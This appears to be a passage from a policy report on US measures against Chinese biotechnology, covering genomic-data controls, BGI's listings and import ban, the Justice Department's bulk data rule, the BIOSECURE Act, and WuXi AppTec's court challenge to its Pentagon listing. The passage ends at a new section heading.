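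The best argument for ending US funding of the Wuhan institute is that the funding did not secure access when it was needed. After the pandemic began, the institute refused to cooperate with its American partner, so investigators could not retrieve records that might have helped establish the virus's origin. Continuing to fund a laboratory achieves little if it can ignore the conditions of its grant. This is a good reason to exclude the Wuhan institute, but a weaker one for excluding every laboratory in China.

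Scientists can also share information through informal contact that governments would not. In January 2020 Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, let Edward Holmes, a colleague based in Australia, publish the first genome of the new virus before Chinese authorities had released one. Vaccine developers began working from it within days. Americans will have fewer such contacts if a generation of scientists avoids working with China.

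Cutting off American funding also does little to stop dangerous work in China, where the state pays for most research. If the pandemic began at the market, neither the ban on gain-of-function research nor better laboratory safety would have prevented it. Preventing another such outbreak would require monitoring the wildlife trade in China and its neighbors, which American scientists cannot do without local partners.

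## Genomic data as a national-security asset

Besides cutting off money for research in China, US officials have tried to keep Americans' genetic data from going there. Genomic data is a record of all or part of a person's DNA sequence. It is one type of omic data, which consists of large-scale measurements of a person's genes, proteins or other molecules. Officials worry mainly about bulk collections of this data, which cover hundreds or millions of people.

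### What a rival could do with the data

The most plausible use of genomic data is developing drugs. A company with many people's DNA and medical records can look for genes that influence a disease and train AI models to suggest treatments. Geneticists broadly agree that such data is valuable. In *Nature* in 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated that drugs supported by genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as drugs without it. But DNA data is much less useful without the medical records, and Chinese companies can also study China's 1.4 billion people. American data would mainly add people of other ancestries. The harm to the United States would be mostly commercial, though the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) warns that omic data could train AI systems with military uses.

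A foreign intelligence service might also use DNA to identify or pressure individuals. Removing names from genetic data does not make it fully anonymous. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2018 that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent in a database of 1.28 million people would find a third cousin or closer relative. Investigators can often use such a match to identify the person. DNA can also reveal a serious inherited disease, or that someone's presumed father is not their biological father.

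The Justice Department goes further and suggests that genomic data could reveal "emotional stability" and "mental capacity" to a spy looking for recruits. Most geneticists would doubt this, because DNA predicts such traits poorly in any one person. The department's most concrete examples of tracking involve phones. Reporters for WIRED bought location data from an American broker and used it to track up to 189 devices inside a German air base that reportedly stores US nuclear weapons. A spy with a limited budget would probably buy location data before genomic data.

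China has already used DNA for mass surveillance in Xinjiang, the western region where it has detained many Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the authorities were collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65, partly through free health checks. Geneticists accept that police can match people and their relatives from these samples, but many object to how the authorities obtained them, and journals have retracted papers because of doubts about consent. China would find it much harder to do the same to Americans, since its police cannot collect samples from whole families in the United States or arrest people there. The risk is more realistic for exiles, whose relatives' DNA may already be in Chinese databases.

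The least plausible fear about genomic data is that it could help someone build a biological weapon that harms one population and spares others. Most geneticists consider such a weapon far-fetched, though the Justice Department mentions bioweapons as a possible use of genomic data. Most human genetic variation occurs within populations, and groups differ mainly in how common particular variants are, so the weapon would miss many of its intended victims and harm many other people. The United States would also be an odd target because Americans have ancestors from all over the world, including China. Scientists cannot rule out every future development, but the fear of such a weapon is a weak reason to restrict data today.

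These distinctions mattered when the department asked for comments on its data rule. Some commenters objected that a small part of someone's genome is unlikely to identify that person. The department replied that some of the risks do not depend on identifying anyone. That answer is reasonable if the worry is drug discovery, but in that case the rule protects an industry more than anyone's privacy.

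### BGI's record

BGI is the Chinese company most closely associated with these fears. It began in 1999 as the Beijing Genomics Institute and sequenced about 1% of the first human genome for the international Human Genome Project. It now sells sequencing services and medical tests, while its affiliate MGI Tech makes sequencing machines. BGI has also worked with American hospitals, and in 2011 it agreed to set up a joint sequencing center with the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

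BGI sells a prenatal test that checks the mother's blood for signs of conditions such as Down syndrome in the fetus. Reuters reported in 2021 that more than 8 million women had taken BGI's prenatal tests, which were on sale in at least 52 countries, though not in the United States. Reuters also reported that BGI had developed the test with the Chinese military and used the data for research on whole populations, but it found no evidence that BGI had broken its privacy agreements with patients. BGI said it had developed the test alone and had never given the authorities data from it for national security or defense.

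Chinese military hospitals do a lot of ordinary medical research, so working with one does not prove that BGI was helping to build weapons. However, Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. Even if BGI has never handed over data, it might be unable to refuse a future request.

Three US departments have placed BGI or its affiliates on lists:

| Date | Department | Companies | Stated concern | Effect |
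|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Commerce | Xinjiang Silk Road BGI, Beijing Liuhe BGI | Abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities | Limits on buying American technology |
| October 2022 | Defense | BGI Genomics | Links to the Chinese military | No immediate penalty |
| March 2023 | Commerce | BGI Research, BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong), Forensic Genomics International | Surveillance and possible military use | Limits on buying American technology |
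| June 2026 | Defense | BGI | Links to the Chinese military | Mainly damage to its reputation at first |
| October 2026 | Homeland Security | BGI Group, BGI Genomics, MGI Tech | Forced labor in Xinjiang | Ban on imports |

The Commerce Department said in 2023 that BGI's work posed a "significant risk" of contributing to government surveillance, according to CNN's *US adds Chinese genetics firms to trade blacklist over surveillance allegations* (2023). The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Welcomes New Sanctions on Chinese DNA Company BGI for Targeting Uyghurs* (2023) supported the trade blacklisting. BGI Group disagreed and suggested that misinformation had influenced the department.

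The Defense Department's 1260H list names what it calls "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A BGI spokesperson said in 2022 that being on the list did not trigger any specific action, according to BioCentury's *BGI Genomics placed on list of Chinese military companies*. The list now matters more because of the BIOSECURE Act's limits on federal purchases.

### The October 2026 import ban

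On 28 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced a ban on imports from BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech, starting the next day. The department imposed the ban under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a 2021 law that allows the government to block goods from companies involved in forced labor in Xinjiang. Customs officers must presume that goods from a company listed under the act involved forced labor unless someone proves otherwise.

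The legal ground was therefore forced labor, but most of the evidence the department described concerned genetic testing. The Straits Times' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese genomics companies* reports the department's claim that BGI Group and BGI Genomics conduct such testing in Xinjiang and that MGI provides equipment for it. The department said the testing helps the government monitor minorities, and that this surveillance supports both internment and forced labor. Vanguard's *US bans imports from Chinese genomics companies* (2026) quotes the department's claim that the companies "helped collect genetic material used to track persecuted ethnic minorities".

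This link to forced labor is less direct than finding forced workers in a company's factory, but the law also covers companies that help the Xinjiang government recruit or transfer forced workers. *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting*, published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese trade expert who called the accusation absurd, partly because it also covered genetic material from plants and animals. Whether the listing is justified depends on how much the testing helped with recruitment or transfers, and the department's public summary gives little detail.

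BGI Group and MGI both denied any involvement in forced labor and said that the United States was a small part of their business. MGI said it would challenge its listing. BGI has long said that it is privately owned, does not serve patients in the United States and has no access to Americans' genetic data (Tang, 2026, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*).

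Some supporters of the ban treated it as a data measure. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called BGI "China's state-controlled DNA collection company" in the committee's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026). But the ban applies to imported goods and does not stop an American laboratory from sending data to China, which a separate rule covers.

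### The Justice Department's data rule

President Biden ordered the Justice Department to write the rule in February 2024, and it took effect under President Trump on 8 April 2025. Requirements for audits and background checks followed in October. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* describes the program as "effectively export controls" on personal data.

The rule restricts Americans from giving certain data to six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", who include:

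- companies with their headquarters in one of those countries, or organized under its laws;
- foreign companies at least half owned by those governments or by other covered persons;
- foreigners who live mainly in one of those countries, or who work for its government or a covered company;
- anyone the attorney general designates.

Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Chinese citizen living in France is not covered unless, for example, she works for a Chinese company. A Chinese citizen in the United States usually counts as a US person, as does a Chinese company's American subsidiary if it is organized only under US law.

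The rule applies once the data covers enough Americans:

| Data | Applies above | Selling it to a covered person | Giving a covered vendor, employee or investor access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic | 100 people | Banned | Banned |
| Three other kinds of omic data: proteins, RNA, and chemical changes that affect how genes work | 1,000 people | Banned | Banned |
| Health records | 10,000 people | Banned | Allowed with safeguards |

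Under the Department of Justice's regulation, *Title 28*, the count adds up all transactions between the same two parties over the previous 12 months. For health records, the safeguards include encryption, masking identities and controlling access. That option does not exist for omic data, so a hospital cannot hire a Chinese company to store 200 Americans' genomes even if it encrypts them. The ban also covers blood, tissue and other samples from which a company could obtain bulk omic data.

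The rule can also apply to AI. In one of the department's examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells access to it in China. If the company should know that the chatbot can reproduce those records, selling access counts as selling the records themselves.

The rule does not restrict work under a federal grant or contract, data that regulators need to approve a drug, or data already open to the public. It also exempts samples that the recipient will use only to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Companies can apply for a license for anything else.

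The rule also does not apply when scientists share data without payment or any other benefit, as when an American and a Chinese scientist exchange genomes while writing a paper together. If the Chinese scientist's university gives the American a grant in return for the same data, the rule forbids it, even though the data would be equally useful to China in both cases. The department wrote the rule to control commercial deals. This limit spares a lot of ordinary science but leaves an obvious way for data to reach China.

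### A laboratory and its Chinese vendor

Suppose a laboratory in Boston studies inherited heart disease with money from a private foundation. In February it pays a company based in Shenzhen to sequence blood samples from 60 Americans, and in September it wants to send samples from 50 more.

The company is a covered person because it is headquartered in China. The samples are for research, so the medical exception does not apply. The first shipment is legal because it is below the threshold, but the second would break the rule by bringing the total to 110 people within 12 months. It would still break the rule if the patients' names were replaced with numbers.

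The answer changes with the details:

- **The company has an American subsidiary.** If the subsidiary is organized only under US law, the laboratory can normally use it. The subsidiary could not then sell the data to its parent in China.
- **The laboratory only wants to measure proteins.** It could send files of protein measurements from all 110 patients, since that threshold is 1,000. It could not send their blood, because the company could also extract DNA from it.
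- **The laboratory uses two unrelated Chinese companies.** The rule counts each company separately, so both shipments could fall below the threshold. But splitting an order to avoid the rule is itself illegal.
- **A federal grant pays for the sequencing.** The Justice Department's rule no longer applies, but the laboratory would have to follow the agency's own restrictions.

### Limits at NIH and in China

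NIH closed part of the gap for federally funded research. Researchers must apply to use some of its databases because these databases contain individuals' genetic and health information. In April 2025 NIH stopped institutions in the same six countries from using them, even for projects it had already approved. Later that year it also barred the scientists it funds from sending Americans' biological samples to those countries. That ban has limited exceptions and applies however few people the samples come from. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research ended all federal funding for life-science research in China.

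In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration acted on another exception by announcing that it would halt new clinical trials that send Americans' living cells to China or other hostile countries for genetic engineering.

China restricted foreign access to its people's genetic data before the United States did. Regulations from 2019 bar foreign organizations from collecting Chinese people's genetic material or taking it out of the country themselves. They need a Chinese partner and, for many projects, government approval. Since 2023, officials must also complete a security review before a Chinese institution shares the genomes of more than 500 people with foreigners. China's rules apply to foreigners from every country, while the American rule is aimed at six. But China can approve large transfers after a review, whereas the American rule bans them unless an exception or license applies.

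China's restrictions strengthen the case for the American rule, but copying them adds another national barrier to research on rare diseases, which scientists understand better when they can combine data from patients in many countries.

NSCEB wanted to keep sensitive data from China while making data easier for Americans to use. It recommended that Congress check whether existing rules prevent China from getting bulk biological data and add new powers if they do not. It also proposed a "Web of Biological Data", run by the Energy Department, through which researchers could find high-quality data from many sources. Much of it would be data on plants, animals and microbes, which the Justice Department's rule does not cover. A large shared collection would be useful for training AI but also attractive to thieves, so NSCEB's two aims depend on good security.

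### How well the controls work

New restrictions cannot recover data that China already has, such as any copies that Chinese researchers kept from NIH's databases. US prosecutors have charged Chinese hackers with stealing personal information on nearly 79 million people from the health insurer Anthem in 2015. That information did not include genomes, but names and birth dates could help someone identify people in a separate genetic database. New restrictions are still useful because genetic data is most valuable in large datasets linked to recent medical records.

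Data can also reach China through other countries. If an American company sells genomes to a European one, the contract must forbid the buyer from reselling them to China. The American company must report a suspected violation within 14 days of learning about it. But it may never find out, and the Justice Department has little power over a European company that breaks the contract.

The gap is wider for services. In another of the department's examples, an American DNA-testing company stores its customers' genomes with a foreign cloud company, which hires people in China to manage the database. If the American company did not arrange this to avoid the rule, neither contract is illegal, even though people in China would have the access to the data that the rule is meant to prevent.

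The department estimated that the rule would affect about 4,500 companies across all kinds of data. A small company would spend roughly $32,000 a year on compliance, and one of the largest would spend about $400,000. Universities also have to check their projects, using guides such as Columbia University's *DOJ Data Security Program*. Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule* has each college department ask whether any employee lives part of the time in one of the six countries. Such questions could make people wary of Chinese colleagues even where the rule allows them to work together.

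The rule's direct effect on research seems small. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, which advises the White House, studied the question for the department in November 2024. None of the collaborations it learned about involved sharing bulk omic data in a way the rule would cover. It found only one active US clinical trial that had more than 100 participants, collected omic data and had a site in China. The study was limited, and some interviewees expected confusion about the rule to slow their work.

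The same finding makes the benefits look smaller, because the rule cannot have stopped much sharing by American scientists if they were sending China very little of this data. The rule may have done more to stop companies from selling data, or to discourage deals that nobody had yet proposed, but these effects are hard to measure. Useful evidence would include how many license requests the department has refused, and whether its investigators have found genomes that reached China through a third country.

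### Human data and pathogen data

One commenter told the Justice Department that restricting omic data would strengthen American biosecurity and biodefense. That is true mainly in the newer sense of "biosecurity". The rule has much less to do with the danger that an AI model could help someone design a harmful virus, because a model learns about viruses mainly from viral data, and American patients' genomes would add little.

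The department deliberately excluded information about pathogens from its definition of human omic data, even when that information is part of a human dataset. A commenter supported the exclusion because such information is important for public health. Scientists tracking an outbreak need to quickly compare samples from many countries, including China.

The Justice Department's rule restricts human data according to who receives it, so an American company can train a model on a million Americans' genomes if it has the right to use them. Hazardous pathogen data needs a different test, because a model trained on it could be dangerous whoever built it. Some developers and scientists therefore want to withhold the most dangerous data from AI training everywhere. The rule does not require this in China or the United States.

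## The BIOSECURE Act and Chinese biotechnology firms

The BIOSECURE Act covers work under federal grants and contracts, which the Justice Department's data rule exempts. Once the Act's bans take effect, probably in 2028, nobody will be able to spend federal money on equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", with some exceptions. Congress took about two years to pass the Act, and the companies it would affect changed their behavior and lost business long before any ban was due to take effect.

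### From named companies to a process

In early 2024, members of both parties promoted bills that would have cut particular Chinese companies off from federal money. Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Included In Draft National Defense Authorization Act Of 2026* lists four: BGI, its affiliate MGI, the sequencing company Complete Genomics, and WuXi AppTec. Other accounts list five because a House version from May 2024 added WuXi Biologics.

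The case against WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics concerned ties to the Chinese army and the handling of clients' secrets, whereas the case against BGI was based on its record with genetic data. In February 2024 the leaders of the House select committee on China and two senators asked the Biden administration to investigate both WuXi companies. They alleged that WuXi AppTec had sponsored events to promote military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the army, and had taken money from funds set up to promote it. They also said that the chief executive of WuXi Biologics had held a post at a military medical academy.

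A month later, Reuters reported that US intelligence officials had told senators that WuXi AppTec had passed an American client's intellectual property to the Chinese authorities without consent. The company said it knew of no such transfer. If the report is right, the transfer is a better reason for caution than an old academic post, because it could happen to any client. But the officials did not publish their evidence, so outsiders cannot check it.

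The trade association BIO at first opposed the legislation. In March 2024 it parted ways with WuXi AppTec, then a member, and supported the bill. BIO then concentrated on how long its members would need to change suppliers, and the May version let existing contracts run until 2032. Representative Jim McGovern, a Democrat, objected that Congress was punishing companies by name without explaining how it had chosen them. His district includes Worcester, Massachusetts, where WuXi Biologics had planned a factory, but his objection would apply to any company on the list.

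The House passed the BIOSECURE Act by 306 votes to 81 in September 2024. Three months later, negotiators left it out of the annual defense bill (Fierce Biotech, *After dodging Biosecure threat, WuXi AppTec faces new security scrutiny from Pentagon*), and the Senate never voted on it separately.

Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, then proposed a new version that named no companies. The Senate added it to its defense bill on 9 October 2025, according to the National Law Review. The final text dates from 7 December (Covington's *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment with Inclusion in FY 2026 NDAA* (2025)). The House approved the defense bill by 312 votes to 112 on 10 December (McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025)), and President Trump signed it on 18 December (White House's *Congressional Bill S.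 1071 Signed Into Law* (2025)). The BIOSECURE Act is section 851 of the defense law.

Most of the changes made the law easier for companies to live with:

| Objection to earlier versions | What the final law does |
|---|---|
| Congress named companies without a hearing | Names none, and gives some companies a chance to reply before designation |
| Every company on the Pentagon's 1260H list would automatically count | Counts only those that also do biotechnology work |
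| Contractors would answer for what they had "reason to believe" about suppliers | Covers only what they know |
| Drug makers might lose Medicare and Medicaid payments | Protects those payments |
| Companies cannot change suppliers quickly | Protects most existing contracts for five years |

The changes fit what the industry had asked for. BIO had stressed the time needed to change suppliers, and other trade groups had warned that sanctions would hamper companies that outsource research and manufacturing. This does not prove whose lobbying produced each change. Moving away from naming companies also addressed McGovern's complaint and made the law harder to challenge in court as a punishment of particular companies.

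### What the law bans

The Act has three bans:

1. A federal agency may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from a company of concern.
2. An agency may not sign, extend or renew a contract with anyone who would use that company's equipment or services to carry out the contract.
3. Nobody may use federal grants or loans to pay for such equipment or services.

"Biotechnology equipment or service" is a broad term that includes instruments for studying or producing biological materials, the software that runs them, and services for research, data storage, disease detection and genealogy, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which administers the designations, can add categories.

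The second ban depends on what the contractor uses for the federal work. Suppose a drug company develops an antibiotic under a federal contract and also sells a weight-loss drug that WuXi AppTec manufactures. If OMB designated WuXi, the company could not use WuXi for the antibiotic. WuXi could still manufacture the weight-loss drug, as long as the company sold that drug only to private customers.

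Sales to the Department of Veterans Affairs would be a problem for drug companies, because those sales require a federal contract. They also affect much larger sums, because Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, and Medicare Part B, which covers drugs that doctors administer to older patients, normally pay for a company's drugs only if it also offers them to the department. Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025) explains that under earlier drafts, a company that lost its contract with the department might have lost those payments too.

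The final law treats the company as having met the requirement if the department decides that the company offered to sell and would have had a contract without the ban. Medicare and Medicaid reimbursement is outside the Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"*. The provision protects those payments but leaves the ban on the department's own purchases in place, so a veterans' hospital could lose access to a drug that Medicare still pays for elsewhere.

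A contractor breaks the rule only if it "knows" that its work will require a designated company's equipment or services. Negotiators removed the words "or has reason to believe", a change that Morrison Foerster (2025) expects to help companies with long supply chains that they do not fully control. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) warns that deliberate ignorance is no defense. Still, a contractor that asks its suppliers few questions faces less legal risk than it would have under the earlier wording.

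The Act exempts certain intelligence work, health care overseas, omic data that is publicly or commercially available, and medical countermeasures in a declared public health emergency. An agency can also waive the bans case by case, but only with OMB's approval and notice to Congress. A waiver lasts up to 365 days, with one possible extension of 180 days, which is short compared with the years a drug takes to develop.

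The Act does not cover equipment that a company of concern no longer produces, so a laboratory can also keep a machine whose maker has since sold that product line to an acceptable company. However, a sequencer may soon be useless without repairs or software updates, and the National Law Review cautions that the exception does not extend to those services from the company of concern.

### How a company gets on the list

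OMB can designate a company in two main ways. The simpler one applies to companies on the Defense Department's 1260H list of "Chinese military companies". OMB only has to find that such a company is involved "to any extent" in making, distributing, providing or buying biotechnology equipment or services.

OMB can also designate a company that is not on the 1260H list. It must then find that the company does biotechnology work, that it acts for or is under the control of the government of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and that it poses a risk to US national security. The risk must come from one of three things:

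- joint research with, support from or affiliation with that country's military, internal security forces or intelligence agencies;
- giving that government omic data obtained through its equipment or services;
- obtaining people's omic data in this way without their express and informed consent.

OMB may add parents, subsidiaries, affiliates and successors of a designated company under certain conditions.

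The two routes give companies quite different protection. OMB must notify a company it wants to designate on its own findings, giving its reasons and supporting information unless security prevents it, and the company has 90 days to respond. OMB gives companies on the 1260H list no such chance, so their designation depends mostly on how carefully the Pentagon did its work. After publication, Arnold & Porter say, any designated company may ask for removal, and OMB has 90 days to consider the request. Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants with Biotechnology Companies of Concern* describes a way off the list that companies designated through the 1260H route cannot use.

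### When the bans begin

Each of the law's deadlines is counted from the step before it. If agencies used all the time allowed, the dates would be roughly as follows. The two steps marked "separate law" come from the 2024 defense act.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | Defense Department may no longer contract directly with 1260H companies (separate law) |
| 18 December 2026 | OMB's first list is due |
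| Mid-June 2027 | OMB's guidance is due, 180 days after the list |
| 30 June 2027 | Defense Department ban extends to 1260H companies' products and services anywhere in a supply chain (separate law) |
| Mid-June 2028 | New federal procurement rule is due, within a year of the guidance |
| Mid-August 2028 | Bans begin for companies on the 1260H route, 60 days after the rule |
| Mid-September 2028 | Bans begin for other designated companies, 90 days after the rule |
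| About June 2033 | Protection for existing contracts ends |

OMB had not published its list by 26 November 2026, according to Legal 500. Agencies could move faster than this timetable, but they could also miss deadlines. They missed the deadline for the replacement policy on dangerous pathogen research by more than ten months.

Companies that were on the 1260H list when Trump signed the Act don't get the five-year protection for existing contracts. BGI and MGI were already on the list, but the Pentagon didn't add WuXi AppTec, Complete Genomics and the sequencing company Novogene until June 2026. A federally funded laboratory with a BGI contract might therefore have to stop using the company in 2028, while one with a WuXi AppTec contract signed before the bans could continue until 2033. Complete Genomics' customers would also get the five extra years, even though the June notice describes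 the company as a BGI subsidiary.

### What the 1260H list is

In 1998, Congress first told the Pentagon to identify Chinese companies owned or controlled by China's army. It widened the category in 2004, created the present list under section 1260H of the 2021 defense act, and widened the category again in December 2024. Since then, a company can qualify if it is "affiliated with" the army or certain government bodies. The law defines affiliation as a "close formal or informal association".

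The list began as a report to Congress, but Congress has since attached penalties to it. Besides the ban on Defense Department contracts, listed companies face limits on some funding from the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The Pentagon also may not hire a contractor whose lobbyist also works for a listed company, so a Chinese company fighting its designation may find it harder to hire lobbyists.

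The June 2026 edition of the Pentagon's 1260H list identified 188 companies, including Alibaba and the carmaker BYD, according to Mondaq's *WuXi AppTec Added To DOW's 1260H List*. The law requires the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company, but most are very short. The department stated in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) that BGI Group was affiliated with the army and China's industry ministry and had knowingly received state help connected with military planning, but it gave no details. Its justification for WuXi AppTec was a single sentence stating that the company was indirectly owned by the state body that oversees government companies and indirectly affiliated with China's defense-industry agency and the army.

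### How WuXi AppTec challenged its listing

WuXi AppTec had been trying to stay off the list for almost two years. It briefed Pentagon officials in August 2024, and the list published the following January did not include it. In October 2025 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote to Congress that WuXi AppTec and seven other companies should be added. WuXi AppTec did not know about the letter when it met officials again in November. In its complaint, WuXi AppTec (2026) argues that the department let it present the facts only after it had already decided.

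In February 2026 the Pentagon released a list that included WuXi AppTec and withdrew it about an hour later. It posted the final version on 8 June. The company sued on 11 June, and on 7 August Judge James Boasberg blocked the government from enforcing the listing while the case continued.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Boasberg found that the Pentagon's internal report misdescribed the sources for each of its three grounds for the listing.

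The ownership claim came from two web posts about an investment fund connected with AVIC, a state-owned aviation company. The Pentagon concluded that the fund held 5.32% of WuXi AppTec, but the 5.32% in the posts was the portion of the fund's assets held in WuXi shares. Boasberg compared the mistake to assuming that a household with 5% of its savings in a large company owns 5% of that company.

WuXi calculated that a 5.32% stake in the company would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. The fund's actual shares were worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company. Boasberg did not need these figures, which were not in the Pentagon's record, because the department had confused the two percentages regardless of the exact amounts.

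For the other two grounds, the Pentagon relied on a Chinese ministry's table of drug studies approved in October 2022. The Pentagon claimed that WuXi had received approval to run studies with five universities under the defense-industry agency and with an army hospital. But the table listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as a "third-party laboratory". The applicants were other organizations, mostly global drug companies, and hospitals ran the studies. In the army hospital's case, the applicant was the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, and the WuXi subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories.

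The same table listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital of one of the five universities. Boasberg observed that if WuXi's smaller role made it a Chinese military company, Michigan would also be one under the Pentagon's reasoning.

These were serious mistakes, especially since judges usually defer to the government on national security and the Pentagon did not claim to have secret evidence. But Boasberg wrote that laboratory work for such a study might count as an affiliation, depending on the relationship. He also wrote that the Pentagon could list the company again if it described the evidence accurately and explained why it met the legal test. His ruling did not address the 2024 report that WuXi had passed on a client's secrets.

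The Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec from its list of Chinese military companies in November "without prejudice to relisting", according to the notice quoted in Global Times' *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*. The lawsuit over the listing continues. The experience of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, suggests that WuXi may not stay off the list for long. The Pentagon removed Hesai in October 2024 and immediately relisted it for new reasons. Hesai went to court and lost.

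Boasberg also called a 1260H listing "necessary" for designation under the BIOSECURE Act, but he cited only the first route. The National Law Review notes that the second route does not depend on the 1260H list, so OMB could still designate WuXi in December on its own findings. OMB would need better evidence than the Pentagon used, because it would have to show both that WuXi acts for the Chinese government or is under its control and that it poses a security risk.

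### The damage before any ban

To get a preliminary injunction, WuXi had to show harm that a later victory could not repair. Within ten days of the listing, customers began asking about it. One American drug company paused all dealings with WuXi, another put its joint projects on hold, and two ended or redirected programs because they wanted to protect their government funding. A supplier stopped its shipments. An online marketplace for research services made WuXi's services available only to customers who obtained a special exception.

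The government replied that these losses were small for a company with $6.7 billion in annual revenue, and that some customers had promised only to wait until WuXi was off the list. Boasberg rejected both arguments. The losses were still growing, and a customer that moves a drug program may have to validate the manufacturing process again, transfer its tests and file new submissions with regulators. A customer that has paid for all that is unlikely to come back. WuXi also could not sue the government for the lost money.

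Much of this evidence came from a WuXi executive and an expert who testified for the company. WuXi's overall business has nevertheless stayed strong. It raised its forecast for 2026, and its Hong Kong shares rose by nearly 80% from their low in early June, according to Mint's *What is WuXi AppTec?*. These figures do not contradict the ruling, since drug programs last for years and losing a customer in June might have its largest effect in 2028. But they suggest that the listing alone did not make most American companies leave.

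In *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2025), the law firm Akin called the ban "seemingly narrow" but predicted that commercial partners would quickly abandon any designated company. Supporters may see this as a benefit, because it could reduce dependence on Chinese contractors well beyond federal work. But a wrongly designated company could lose customers permanently before OMB answered its request for removal.

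### What WuXi and China say

WuXi AppTec denies that it is under military or government control, works for the army or takes part in military-civil fusion, as Infobae's *EE.UU. retira a la farmacéutica china Wuxi AppTec de su lista negra* (2026) reports. It says it has never received money from the Communist Party or the army. Its founder and controlling shareholder, Li Ge, is a US citizen, as are most of its directors. A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the company had passed 69 inspections by regulators in 2024. Those inspections are good evidence about the quality of its work, but drug regulators do not usually investigate military links.

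None of these points addresses the concern that Chinese law could force even an honest company to help the intelligence services. But that concern also applies to BGI and every other company in China, so it isn't a reason for the US government to designate WuXi and not its Chinese competitors.

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and using discriminatory lists to hold back Chinese companies. In Global Times, the trade expert He Weiwen called WuXi's listing an attempt to suppress China's biotechnology industry "under a pretext". A commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026), made a similar argument the day after the October import ban on BGI and MGI.

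Boasberg's ruling supports the Chinese complaint that the evidence against WuXi was poor. It doesn't show that the Pentagon meant to help American competitors, since careless research would explain the same errors. Supporters of the BIOSECURE Act have also been open about wanting to move business to the United States. When the Treasury proposed limits on American investment in Chinese biotechnology in October 2026, John Moolenaar of the House select committee on China welcomed them as a step towards medicines "researched, developed, and made in America" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026). He complained that American laboratories were standing empty while American companies helped China's industry grow. The industrial and security motives are both real, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

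### What the Act does about misuse

The BIOSECURE Act regulates which companies can sell biotechnology to buyers using federal money. It sets no rules for handling pathogens, screening orders of synthetic DNA, or building and releasing AI models. The Act will forbid a federally funded laboratory from ordering harmless DNA from a designated Chinese company, but it does not restrict the laboratory from ordering a dangerous sequence from an American company that never screens its orders.

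The BIOSECURE Act could cover a Chinese company's AI software for analyzing DNA, particularly if the software runs the company's machines or comes with its data services. But the Act would not apply if an American chatbot gave a novice dangerous advice, even if the chatbot's developer had federal contracts.

Supporters can reply that the Act was meant to counter foreign adversaries. K&L Gates' *BIOSECURE Act* (2026) describes the concern behind it as adversaries using laboratory equipment and data services to get sensitive biological information or gain influence over supply chains. On this view, a hostile government is the attacker with the most resources, so denying it data and leverage makes sense even if that does nothing about lone attackers.

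The Justice Department's data rule exempts the work of scientists with federal grants, who have so far had to follow each agency's own data restrictions. The Act will replace those with one rule for every agency, at least for designated companies. But like the Justice Department's rule, the Act does little to stop anyone from designing a dangerous virus.

The supply argument is more relevant to outbreaks. If drug companies move work away from Chinese contractors, the Chinese government will have less power to interrupt American drug supplies during an epidemic. But the Act provides no money for replacement factories, and contractors outside China may still need Chinese chemicals. The emergency exception lets agencies buy countermeasures from designated companies during an outbreak. This is sensible, because refusing a useful vaccine on account of its manufacturer would cause deaths, but it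 also implies that the country might still need those companies.

Federal purchasing rules can promote safety more directly. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Like the BIOSECURE Act, the framework restricted what federal money could buy, but eligibility depended on a supplier's safety practices, not its nationality. A Chinese company could qualify by screening properly. Better screening would not get that company off the BIOSECURE Act's list, so the Act gives it no incentive to improve its screening.

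## What dependence on Chinese drug manufacturing costs to undo

How hard it is for a drug company to stop relying on China depends on what it gets there. American developers of new drugs hire Chinese companies such as WuXi for laboratory work and manufacturing. Makers of cheap generic medicines, many of them in India, buy ingredients there. Large drug companies also license new drugs that Chinese scientists discovered. These are separate problems, though people in Washington often treat them as one. Moving every WuXi contract to the United States, for example, would do almost nothing for the supply of common antibiotics.

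### Contract work on new drugs

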